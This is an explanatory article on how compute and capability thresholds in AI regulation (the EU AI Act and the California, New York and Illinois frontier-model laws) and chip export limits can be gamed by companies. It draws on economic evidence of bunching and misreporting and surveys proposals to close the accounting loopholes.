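# How Automatic Trigger Rules in AI Governance Can Be Gamed, and What Protects Them

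## What is an automatic trigger rule, and which ones apply to AI developers?

An automatic trigger rule requires a stated response whenever a measured signal meets a stated condition, without anyone having to decide each time whether to respond. Governments and AI companies use such rules to determine which AI models need oversight, and when. In the European Union, a developer that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations must notify the European Commission. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", defined as any of four kinds of grave event, within 15 days of discovering it. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that require certain safeguards before the release of a model that shows a certain dangerous ability.

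The alternative is discretion, where an official or an executive looks at the facts and chooses the response case by case. A trigger rule is faster and easier to predict, but developers, their rivals and outsiders can all see the trigger condition in advance and try to influence whether the response follows. The result may be a missed trigger, where the rule's purpose calls for a response but none follows, or a false trigger, where a response follows even though the rule's purpose doesn't call for one.

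### The parts of a trigger rule

Every automatic trigger rule has six parts, and someone can influence each of them. The table uses the EU rule as an example.

| Part | In the EU rule | How someone could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Operations used in training | Gain ability by means that add little to the count |
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | Stop just below the line, or press lawmakers to move it |
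| Method of measurement | A convention for which operations count | Pick the reading that leaves work out |
| Who measures | The developer | Count late, or carelessly |
| Response | Notice to the Commission, then safety duties | Perform the duties thinly |
| Override | The Commission may accept that a model is an exception | Argue for an exception |

Only a developer can do some of these things, but anyone with influence over the text can do others. Thresholds sometimes change before a law takes effect. The California State Assembly recorded two such changes in its analysis of SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. Amendments raised the revenue level that marks a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

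### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs in training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an amount of work, where a chip's rating is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of scale: one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. (Newer chips are faster, and no real run sustains the rated speed.)

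Lawmakers want to know what a model can do before its release, but good tests of dangerous ability are slow, costly and disputed. Compute serves as a proxy for ability because of scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers train it with more compute, data and parameters. Fewer errors tend to bring more ability, though less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, cites OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

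Three practical features make compute more convenient than other possible triggers. First, developers know the figure early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the AI Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, including an upfront allocation of compute, so a provider can tell beforehand that its model will cross the threshold. Second, compute can be counted, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Third, the figure is hard to lower without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a less capable, and so less dangerous, model.

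The main doubt is whether a fixed compute threshold will keep matching the ability it was meant to mark, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months; the law-journal article reports about nine months for language models. At the slower rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2 × 10^25 in three years. At the faster rate, it would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

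Refinement after the main training run makes compute thresholds easier to game. Heim and Koessler report that it can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They also report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the main run's compute, and that the largest case they knew of in 2024 took 14%. These figures weaken their claim that compute is hard to circumvent. A developer that keeps training compute below the threshold and then refines the model heavily may lose little capability.

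They respond by using compute only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for notification and testing, and they would base a model's safeguards on the test results. They expect the drift to be gradual enough for regulators to follow, whereas Hooker (2024) warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They also concede that nobody can say in general which way a threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings small firms and well-understood models within reach of the old threshold.

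### The laws in force and pending

Four statutes now use a compute threshold of this kind. Three are American state laws that share most of their wording.

| Rule | Condition | Main responses | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, serious-incident reports | In force since August 2024 |
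| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report at release; incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; safety framework for large developers | Enacted September 29, 2025; in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Similar, but incident report in 72 hours, or 24 | Final version signed March 27, 2026; in effect January 1, 2027 |
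| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 6, 2026; in effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The European rule is the least automatic of the four. Article 51 classifies a model with "high impact capabilities" as having systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has those capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as consolidated on July 27, 2026, marks no amendment to it. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate models itself and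 amend the threshold as technology changes. Article 55 requires developers of models with this classification to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.

The state laws are less flexible because their definition of a "frontier model" allows no exceptions. It covers any foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. All four statutes count at least some of the computation done after the main training run.

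AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) contains several triggers that build on one another. Crossing 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. It must then publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report any critical safety incident it discovers to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

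The later triggers apply only if the first is met, which means a developer can avoid all of them by staying below it. The statute requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for others, so a developer whose model stays under 10^26 operations does not have to report an incident under this law, however serious it is. The revenue test leaves a smaller gap. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue can train a frontier model without having to produce a safety framework, and one whose revenue passes the threshold in January stays in the class with fewer duties until the next calendar year.

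New York's law ended up with the same design. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill first combined the 10^26 figure with a second test, compute costs above $100 million. The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's definitions, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York wording leaves a company less room to delay its report by avoiding a conclusion. New York's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large frontier developers, although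 smaller ones must also report incidents.

Illinois also starts its 72 hours at reasonable belief. As a check on the developer's own account, it requires an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires this.

The tenfold gap between the EU and state thresholds is smaller than it sounds, because the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. EU lawmakers set their threshold to catch the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful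 of models exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models that are dangerous while catching large ones that have become ordinary.

California's remedy is a yearly review, starting by January 1, 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. The statute directs the department to favor definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Only the Legislature can make any changes. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

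### The federal position

No binding federal threshold exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required companies to notify the government of models above 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the three state laws still use the 10^26 figure. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, as Crowell & Moring note, gave no compute figure. It lets the director of the National Security Agency determine which models qualify, with almost complete discretion. Without a published threshold, developers cannot deliberately stay just below it, but they also cannot plan around it.

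### If-then commitments and company frameworks

Companies based their rules on a different signal, the model's measured ability. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, by a writer who had helped develop the idea the year before, calls such rules "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does.

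His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

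His first reason for writing the commitment down beforehand, rather than having executives judge each model as it arrives, is that people who disagree about the risk can still accept the same commitment. Some expect the dangerous ability soon, while those who expect it never to arrive think the commitment will require little of them beyond testing. A stated condition also gives test designers a definite target and managers a date to plan toward. Anthropic, for instance, said that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level. In their 2024 frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular levels of ability to particular safeguards, while Google DeepMind named the levels but left the safeguards to case-by-case decision, saying it intended to match them up later. Under DeepMind's version, staff could learn from a test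 result that some response was required, but not which one.

The primer acknowledges that nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets the weapons condition, so developers use easier tests. A poor score on these suggests that the model lacks the ability, but a good score does not prove that it has it. The primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that the response is due when tests show the model approaching the ability. It also allows for an escape clause, which would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival came close to building something more capable. In terms of the six parts, this is an override controlled by the company the rule is supposed to bind. According to the primer, voluntary commitments were unlikely to hold back companies racing toward large commercial opportunities, and regulation would have to follow.

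The three state laws have partly turned voluntary if-then commitments into legal duties. Large frontier developers that exceed the laws' compute and revenue thresholds must define their own capability thresholds, publish them in a framework and comply with it. The company still writes the condition and runs the tests, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an outside auditor to report on whether the company has substantially complied, but not on whether it put its threshold in the right place.

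## Why does a published threshold invite strategic behaviour, and does it happen?

Under the EU rule, a developer that stops training at 10^25 operations normally owes none of the duties for models with systemic risk, while one that goes slightly further owes all of them. Economists call this a notch, a point where a small change in the signal causes a jump in cost. Anyone whose plans fall just above a notch has a reason to end up just below it, and that reason is stronger when the jump is larger or the plan costs less to change.

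### How far a notch reaches

Let x be the size of a training run in powers of ten, so that x = 25 means 10^25 operations. A developer has an ideal size, x∗, beyond which more compute would not be worth its price. If the run is larger or smaller than x∗, the developer loses (b/2)(x − x∗)², where a higher b means a larger loss for the same gap. If the run is above the threshold T, the developer loses a further C, which covers everything compliance involves.

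If x∗ is below T, the developer trains the model it wanted and the rule makes no difference. If x∗ is above T, the developer has two sensible options. It can train at x∗ and incur C, or it can stop exactly at T and lose (b/2)(x∗ − T)² because the model is smaller than it wanted. At any size in between, it would incur C in full and still fall short of x∗. Stopping at T is better for the developer when (b/2)(x∗ − T)² is less than C, that is, when x∗ − T is less than √(2C/b).

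In an invented example, b is $400 million, which means a run ten times too small loses the developer $200 million, and C is $8 million. Then √(2C/b) is 0.2, so a developer will cut any run planned at between 10^25 and 10^25.2 (about 1.58 × 10^25) operations down to 10^25. A developer that planned 1.3 × 10^25 loses $2.6 million by cutting its run to the threshold but saves $8 million. One that planned 2 × 10^25 would lose $18 million by cutting, so it goes ahead and complies. Across many developers, this produces a cluster of models at the threshold and none between the threshold and 1.58 × 10^25.

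Because of the square root, the window widens slowly as compliance becomes more expensive. Raising C fourfold, to $32 million, moves the window's upper edge only to 2.5 × 10^25. The true cost may also be much lower than $8 million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into line with the AI Act. If C were roughly that sum, a developer would shrink only runs planned below about 1.11 × 10^25. A developer may, however, want to avoid a delayed release or a regulator's questions more than the paperwork.

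Growth in training compute further weakens the incentive for the leading companies. At the fourfold yearly increase that Heim and Koessler report, the compute a developer plans to use grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year and passes through a window of 0.2 powers of ten in about four months. Such a developer would gain only a short delay by stopping at the threshold. The notch matters more to companies whose plans stay near the threshold for years because they have less money or train efficiently.

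### Four responses, and which of them defeat the rule

So far, the developer's only way to get below the threshold has been to train less. In practice, it could also do the same work but relabel part of it, so that this part falls outside the count or into a category with lighter duties. It could misreport the figure, or change the timing by finishing before the rule takes effect or delaying the point at which the count passes the threshold.

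A developer that stays under the threshold by building a smaller model does not necessarily defeat the rule's purpose, since a smaller model is generally less dangerous, unless the developer restores the lost ability in ways the count leaves out. Relabelling and misreporting defeat the purpose because the model is just as dangerous but the response is never triggered.

Shifting the timing defeats a rule's purpose for as long as the delay lasts, and stockpiling can make that delay long. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason for acting quickly on chip exports, after companies asked for more notice of its 2022 rule. It argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

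All four responses also make the signal less informative. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." Before a compute rule exists, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations usually comes from a developer that wanted a model of that size. Once the rule exists, some of these models come from developers that wanted to use more compute and are looking for other ways to gain the same ability. This makes compute a worse guide to ability at the threshold, where regulators rely on it most.

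### Avoision

Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is lawful, from evasion, which is not. Avoision lies between them and is conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Misreporting is evasion, training a smaller model is ordinary avoidance, and most relabelling falls somewhere between the two.

Yew and colleagues catalogued avoision tactics that the AI Act might invite. They included a tactic only if it complied with the Act's wording, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the company. They sorted the tactics into three tiers by how much of the Act the company would escape.

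In the first tier, a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope. It might run its AI system abroad, have a person there read the output and make a decision, and argue that only the human decision reaches the EU. In the second, it claims an exemption, for example by presenting commercial work as scientific research. The paper cites Japan as a precedent, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. In the third, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. It could sell a product for schools, which is high-risk under the Act, as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. Keeping a model's counted compute under 10^25 floating-point operations also belongs in this tier.

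The catalogue is a list of possibilities. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new, so they argue largely from other industries. Courts have yet to interpret the Act and may reject some of these arguments. Its preamble already addresses the argument about foreign decisions by extending the rules to providers abroad whose output is intended for use in the EU.

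### Bunching below 50 employees

If people respond to a notch, the data should show bunching, an excess of cases just on the side with the lighter burden. French labor law is a good test because many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. These include setting up a works council, which represents staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee, and sharing profits with workers.

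*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls smoothly as size rises, so the paper compares the actual numbers around 50 employees with a smooth curve. Its main estimates, which cover 41,067 manufacturing firms in 2000, show a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and a shortage of firms up to about 59. American firms show no such bulge. Among French firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% had the same number for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

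Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the distortion that the duties cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. The jump in cost at the fiftieth employee was small, about a fifth of an average worker's yearly wage. In the notch calculation, b is low here because a firm gives up very little by being one or two people short of its ideal size, so even a modest C is enough to keep it below the threshold.

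But employers had declared the headcounts in the tax data themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the headcounts from payroll records, which give the start date, end date and hours of every job. They used the tax form's definition of headcount, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

They then compared the two figures firm by firm. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% as the true number reached 50. Understating by one employee became more common at a true size of 50, understating by two at 51, and so on. Whatever the size of the error, it was most common where it brought the declared number to exactly 49, a pattern that careless counting wouldn't produce.

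Understating headcount worked because others relied on the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the true headcount passed it. A union looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared figure. A wrong headcount on the tax form carried no tax penalty, whereas errors in payroll filings could bring heavy fines. Firms that understated their size kept growing about as fast as the others, so they had not actually reduced their activity.

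Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much, because lying to the authorities could bring fines and prison sentences, and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also found that hours and investment per worker rose near the threshold, which suggests that firms were really making do with fewer people, and they still saw a break in the payroll data, though a weaker one. The investment evidence is less convincing because misreporting could produce the same rise. A firm that has 51 workers and declares 49 will appear to invest 4% more per worker. Some firms may have held back from hiring, but the match between the errors and the threshold makes misreporting the better explanation for most of the spike.

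This matters for compute thresholds because AI developers also count their own training compute. If models did cluster just under 10^25 operations, a regulator could not tell from the cluster alone whether the developers had used less compute or left some of it out of their count.

### Chips built to fit under export limits

The clearest case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing performance with a fast interconnect, the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly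 the speed of Nvidia's A100.

By November, Nvidia was selling a replacement, the A800, which had a link of 400 gigabytes per second. Its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so. Nvidia said that customers could not program the chip to go faster. It later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relays a Reuters report that the H800's link was about half as fast as the H100's. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences but confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800.

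The government rewrote the limits in October 2023. In a summary of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had dropped link speed as a test and kept the limit on total processing performance. That measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is 4,800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A800, which comes to 4,992, or 4% over a limit that now applied regardless of link speed.

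The agency added a second limit, on performance density, to preempt future workarounds. Performance density is processing performance divided by chip area. Without this limit, a manufacturer could replace one powerful chip with several small ones, each under the limit on total performance. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping certain chips that fell just short of the limits. According to Export Compliance Daily, this lower band includes chips with a total performance of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92. The publication quotes the agency's reason for the change, that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

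That description fits the A800, so by the agency's own standard the redesign defeated the first rule's purpose. But Nvidia broke no law and the published limits allowed the chip, so one could as easily call the redesign compliance. The problem was the choice of signal, because the 2022 limits let a manufacturer escape them by reducing link speed alone, and the A800 kept all of its computing speed.

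For its next China designs, the H20, L20 and L2, Nvidia had to reduce processing performance itself to stay under the limits, because link speed was no longer part of the test. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The company was still designing to the limits, but they now applied to something closer to what the government cared about, so complying required a real reduction in capability.

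Since then, officials' decisions have counted for more than the numerical limits. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the limits, and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse export licenses, but a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 made the review more flexible (Mayer Brown, 2026).

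Chips above the limits, such as Nvidia's H200, can therefore reach China if officials approve the sale. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control agency, told Congress on July 14 that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

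The same month, the Commerce Department acted against a different workaround, in which Chinese companies barred from buying advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a new rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

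The chip case is so clear partly because exceeding the threshold would have lost Nvidia its Chinese market for these chips, while slowing a link by a third cost it little. Few model developers face such a lopsided incentive. Their compliance costs are modest beside the value of a better model, and training a smaller one is a real sacrifice. Nvidia's conduct is good evidence that companies will design products to stay under a published threshold when the stakes are high and the change is cheap, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory will shrink a training run to avoid notifying the European Commission.

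### What is known about model developers

Nobody appears to have published a study of bunching near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and such a study would have had very little data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates for April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. Those 30 models do not prove that the EU threshold fails to deter anyone, because its duties did not apply until August 2025.

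With so few cases, chance can easily hide an effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that six models would normally fall in the window just above the threshold and developers cut half of them down to 10^25, leaving three. Even if developers had changed nothing, ordinary variation around an average of six would leave three or fewer about 15% of the time.

Training compute is also poorly measured. Developers of most well-known commercial models do not disclose it, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, so researchers work from outside estimates, such as 2.2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. When Garicano and colleagues added random errors to the firm sizes in a theoretical example, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.65, the effect of the 50-employee rule became almost impossible to see. An error of that size is wider than the whole window from 10^25 to 1.58 × 10^25.

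Developers have reasons other than the rule to train with less compute, so even a clear surplus of models below the threshold would not prove gaming. Training with less compute saves money, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that research incentives already favour methods that need less of it. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for each user. If a developer releases a strong model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the public record looks the same whether it wanted to stay clear of the AI Act or to spend less on chips.

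The two motives, saving money and avoiding the threshold, should produce different patterns once there are enough models to compare. Efforts to save money lower compute for runs of every size, while the threshold affects only runs planned just above it. A convincing test would look for a gap just above 10^25 that was absent before August 2025 and has no counterpart at other round numbers, since engineers may aim for round numbers anyway. There may soon be enough models for such a test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A developer's internal plans could settle an individual case much sooner. If a company had budgeted a run at 1.4 × 10^25 operations and then cut it to 9.9 × 10^24 with no change in chip prices or in the model's design, saving money would be a poor explanation for the cut.

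## How can a developer keep a model's counted compute below the line?

A developer can build a more capable model than 10^25 operations would normally produce, and still avoid the EU's duties, by using methods that add little or nothing to the count. Some of these methods reduce the computation needed, while others move it outside the legal definition of training. Lawmakers can bring the excluded computation back into the count by widening the definition, but they can only respond to a reduction in computation by lowering the threshold.

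### A model at 90% of the threshold

For most language models, training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

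A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 operations to improve it. That is enough to train it on another 3.3 trillion tokens, or to have a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of practice material, since writing needs only the forward pass. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the EU threshold only if the later work counts.

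A wrong answer can now cost the developer money. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Four routes to more ability

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to raise a model's ability while keeping its counted compute low. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while President Biden's order was still in force and compared the order's threshold with the EU's.

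Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, continue on general-purpose data and call the second stage fine-tuning. Both stages adjust the same weights in the same way, so the result may be about as capable as a model trained in one long run. The relabeling doesn't reduce the total compute used, so it helps a developer escape the threshold only if the rule treats each training run separately. The Biden order left it unclear whether the second stage counted, whereas the AI Act's preamble expressly includes fine-tuning in the total.

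Pistillo and Villalobos worried that counting all fine-tuning would overwhelm regulators. Most fine-tuning runs are small, and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that a model's prediction error has to fall by about 2% before one can be 95% sure the improvement is real, and that under a standard scaling law this takes 14.4% more compute. The calculation assumes that an operation used for fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one used for the main training run, which is often untrue.

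Reusing an existing model can save much more compute. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary text contains only the word the writer chose, so each example carries more information. The student can keep much of the teacher's ability because the teacher has already done the compute-intensive learning.

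Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation cuts compute by up to about tenfold. They cite similar figures for kickstarting and reincarnation, two techniques in which a trained system helps train a new one by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The tenfold figure is generous, because it rests partly on students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model is not necessarily as able. In a like-for-like comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinarily trained ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, a student trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.25 × 10^25.

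The teacher can be below the threshold, or a developer can train a teacher above it, keep that model off the market and release only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. Alternatively, they suggest a threshold ten times lower for every model made by reuse (10^24 FLOP in the EU). This lower threshold would treat the student of a weak teacher as strictly as the student of a strong one. Regulating students by their teacher's compute matches the danger more closely, but it works only if the regulator knows the teacher exists.

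Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the enlarged network. The enlarged network learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Experiments, mostly on models that are tiny by current standards, have found compute savings of 20% to 76%. The AI Act probably counts both stages of training, since it refers to "cumulative" computation, but the total is still lower than it would be for a model trained from scratch. At a saving of 50%, a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 operations from scratch would take 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 for a wider margin of safety.

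A developer can also shift compute from training to inference, which means running the finished model. The model might write many answers and select the best, or reason at length before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can make up for training with about 100 times less. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more per request can make up for training with 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

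On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. But the operator has to run the extra computation for every request, so this route suits a few hard problems better than a product with millions of users. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. That would be difficult to do before release, because customers often decide how long a model runs.

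### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer to these accounting questions. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

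A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has produced, unless the data is publicly accessible. The count includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts all 100. Public data is exempt because nobody may be able to tell synthetic data from other public material. In the example, a developer that spends 2 × 10^24 operations on generating data would cross the threshold if it kept the data private but stay below if it published it. However, publishing gives the data to rivals, which is a real deterrent.

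The Commission also leaves out purely diagnostic work such as safety tests, which is sensible because more testing would otherwise move a developer closer to the threshold. Experiments don't count either if they produce only knowledge for the staff. More surprisingly, the Commission excludes compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Both can add a lot to the final model's ability.

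Another part of the guidelines may narrow the gap created by leaving a teacher model's compute out of its student's count. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. On that reading, a student could share the classification of a teacher from the same developer. The guidelines do not settle this, and they would help less if the teacher belonged to another company, because different rules would then apply.

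It is also unclear whether the duties cover a teacher model that is never released. They fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Commission counts some internal use as doing so, if the use is essential to a product or service for others. Using the teacher to train a student model for sale might qualify, but the Commission decides case by case.

Even where the definition is clear, developers have leeway in measuring compute. They may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, and the disputed 2 × 10^24 would fit within the margin. Developers must document their assumptions and may not use the allowance to omit work they know about, but it makes a deliberate undercount hard to distinguish from an honest estimate.

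### The proposal for the Joint Research Centre

The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published a different scheme by outside experts. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call it "inclusionary by default". They argue that training methods change too quickly for regulators to keep an accurate list of techniques, so a general test should decide which computations count. Under this test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

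Reinforcement learning shows why the proposal includes the second condition. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the operations. The proposal counts the search because its results depended on what the system had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training another system.

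By the same logic, Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare it to an ordinary dataset and see no reason to distinguish between a company that generates such data and one that buys it. They acknowledge a tension with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Their scheme is narrower than the Commission's on this point.
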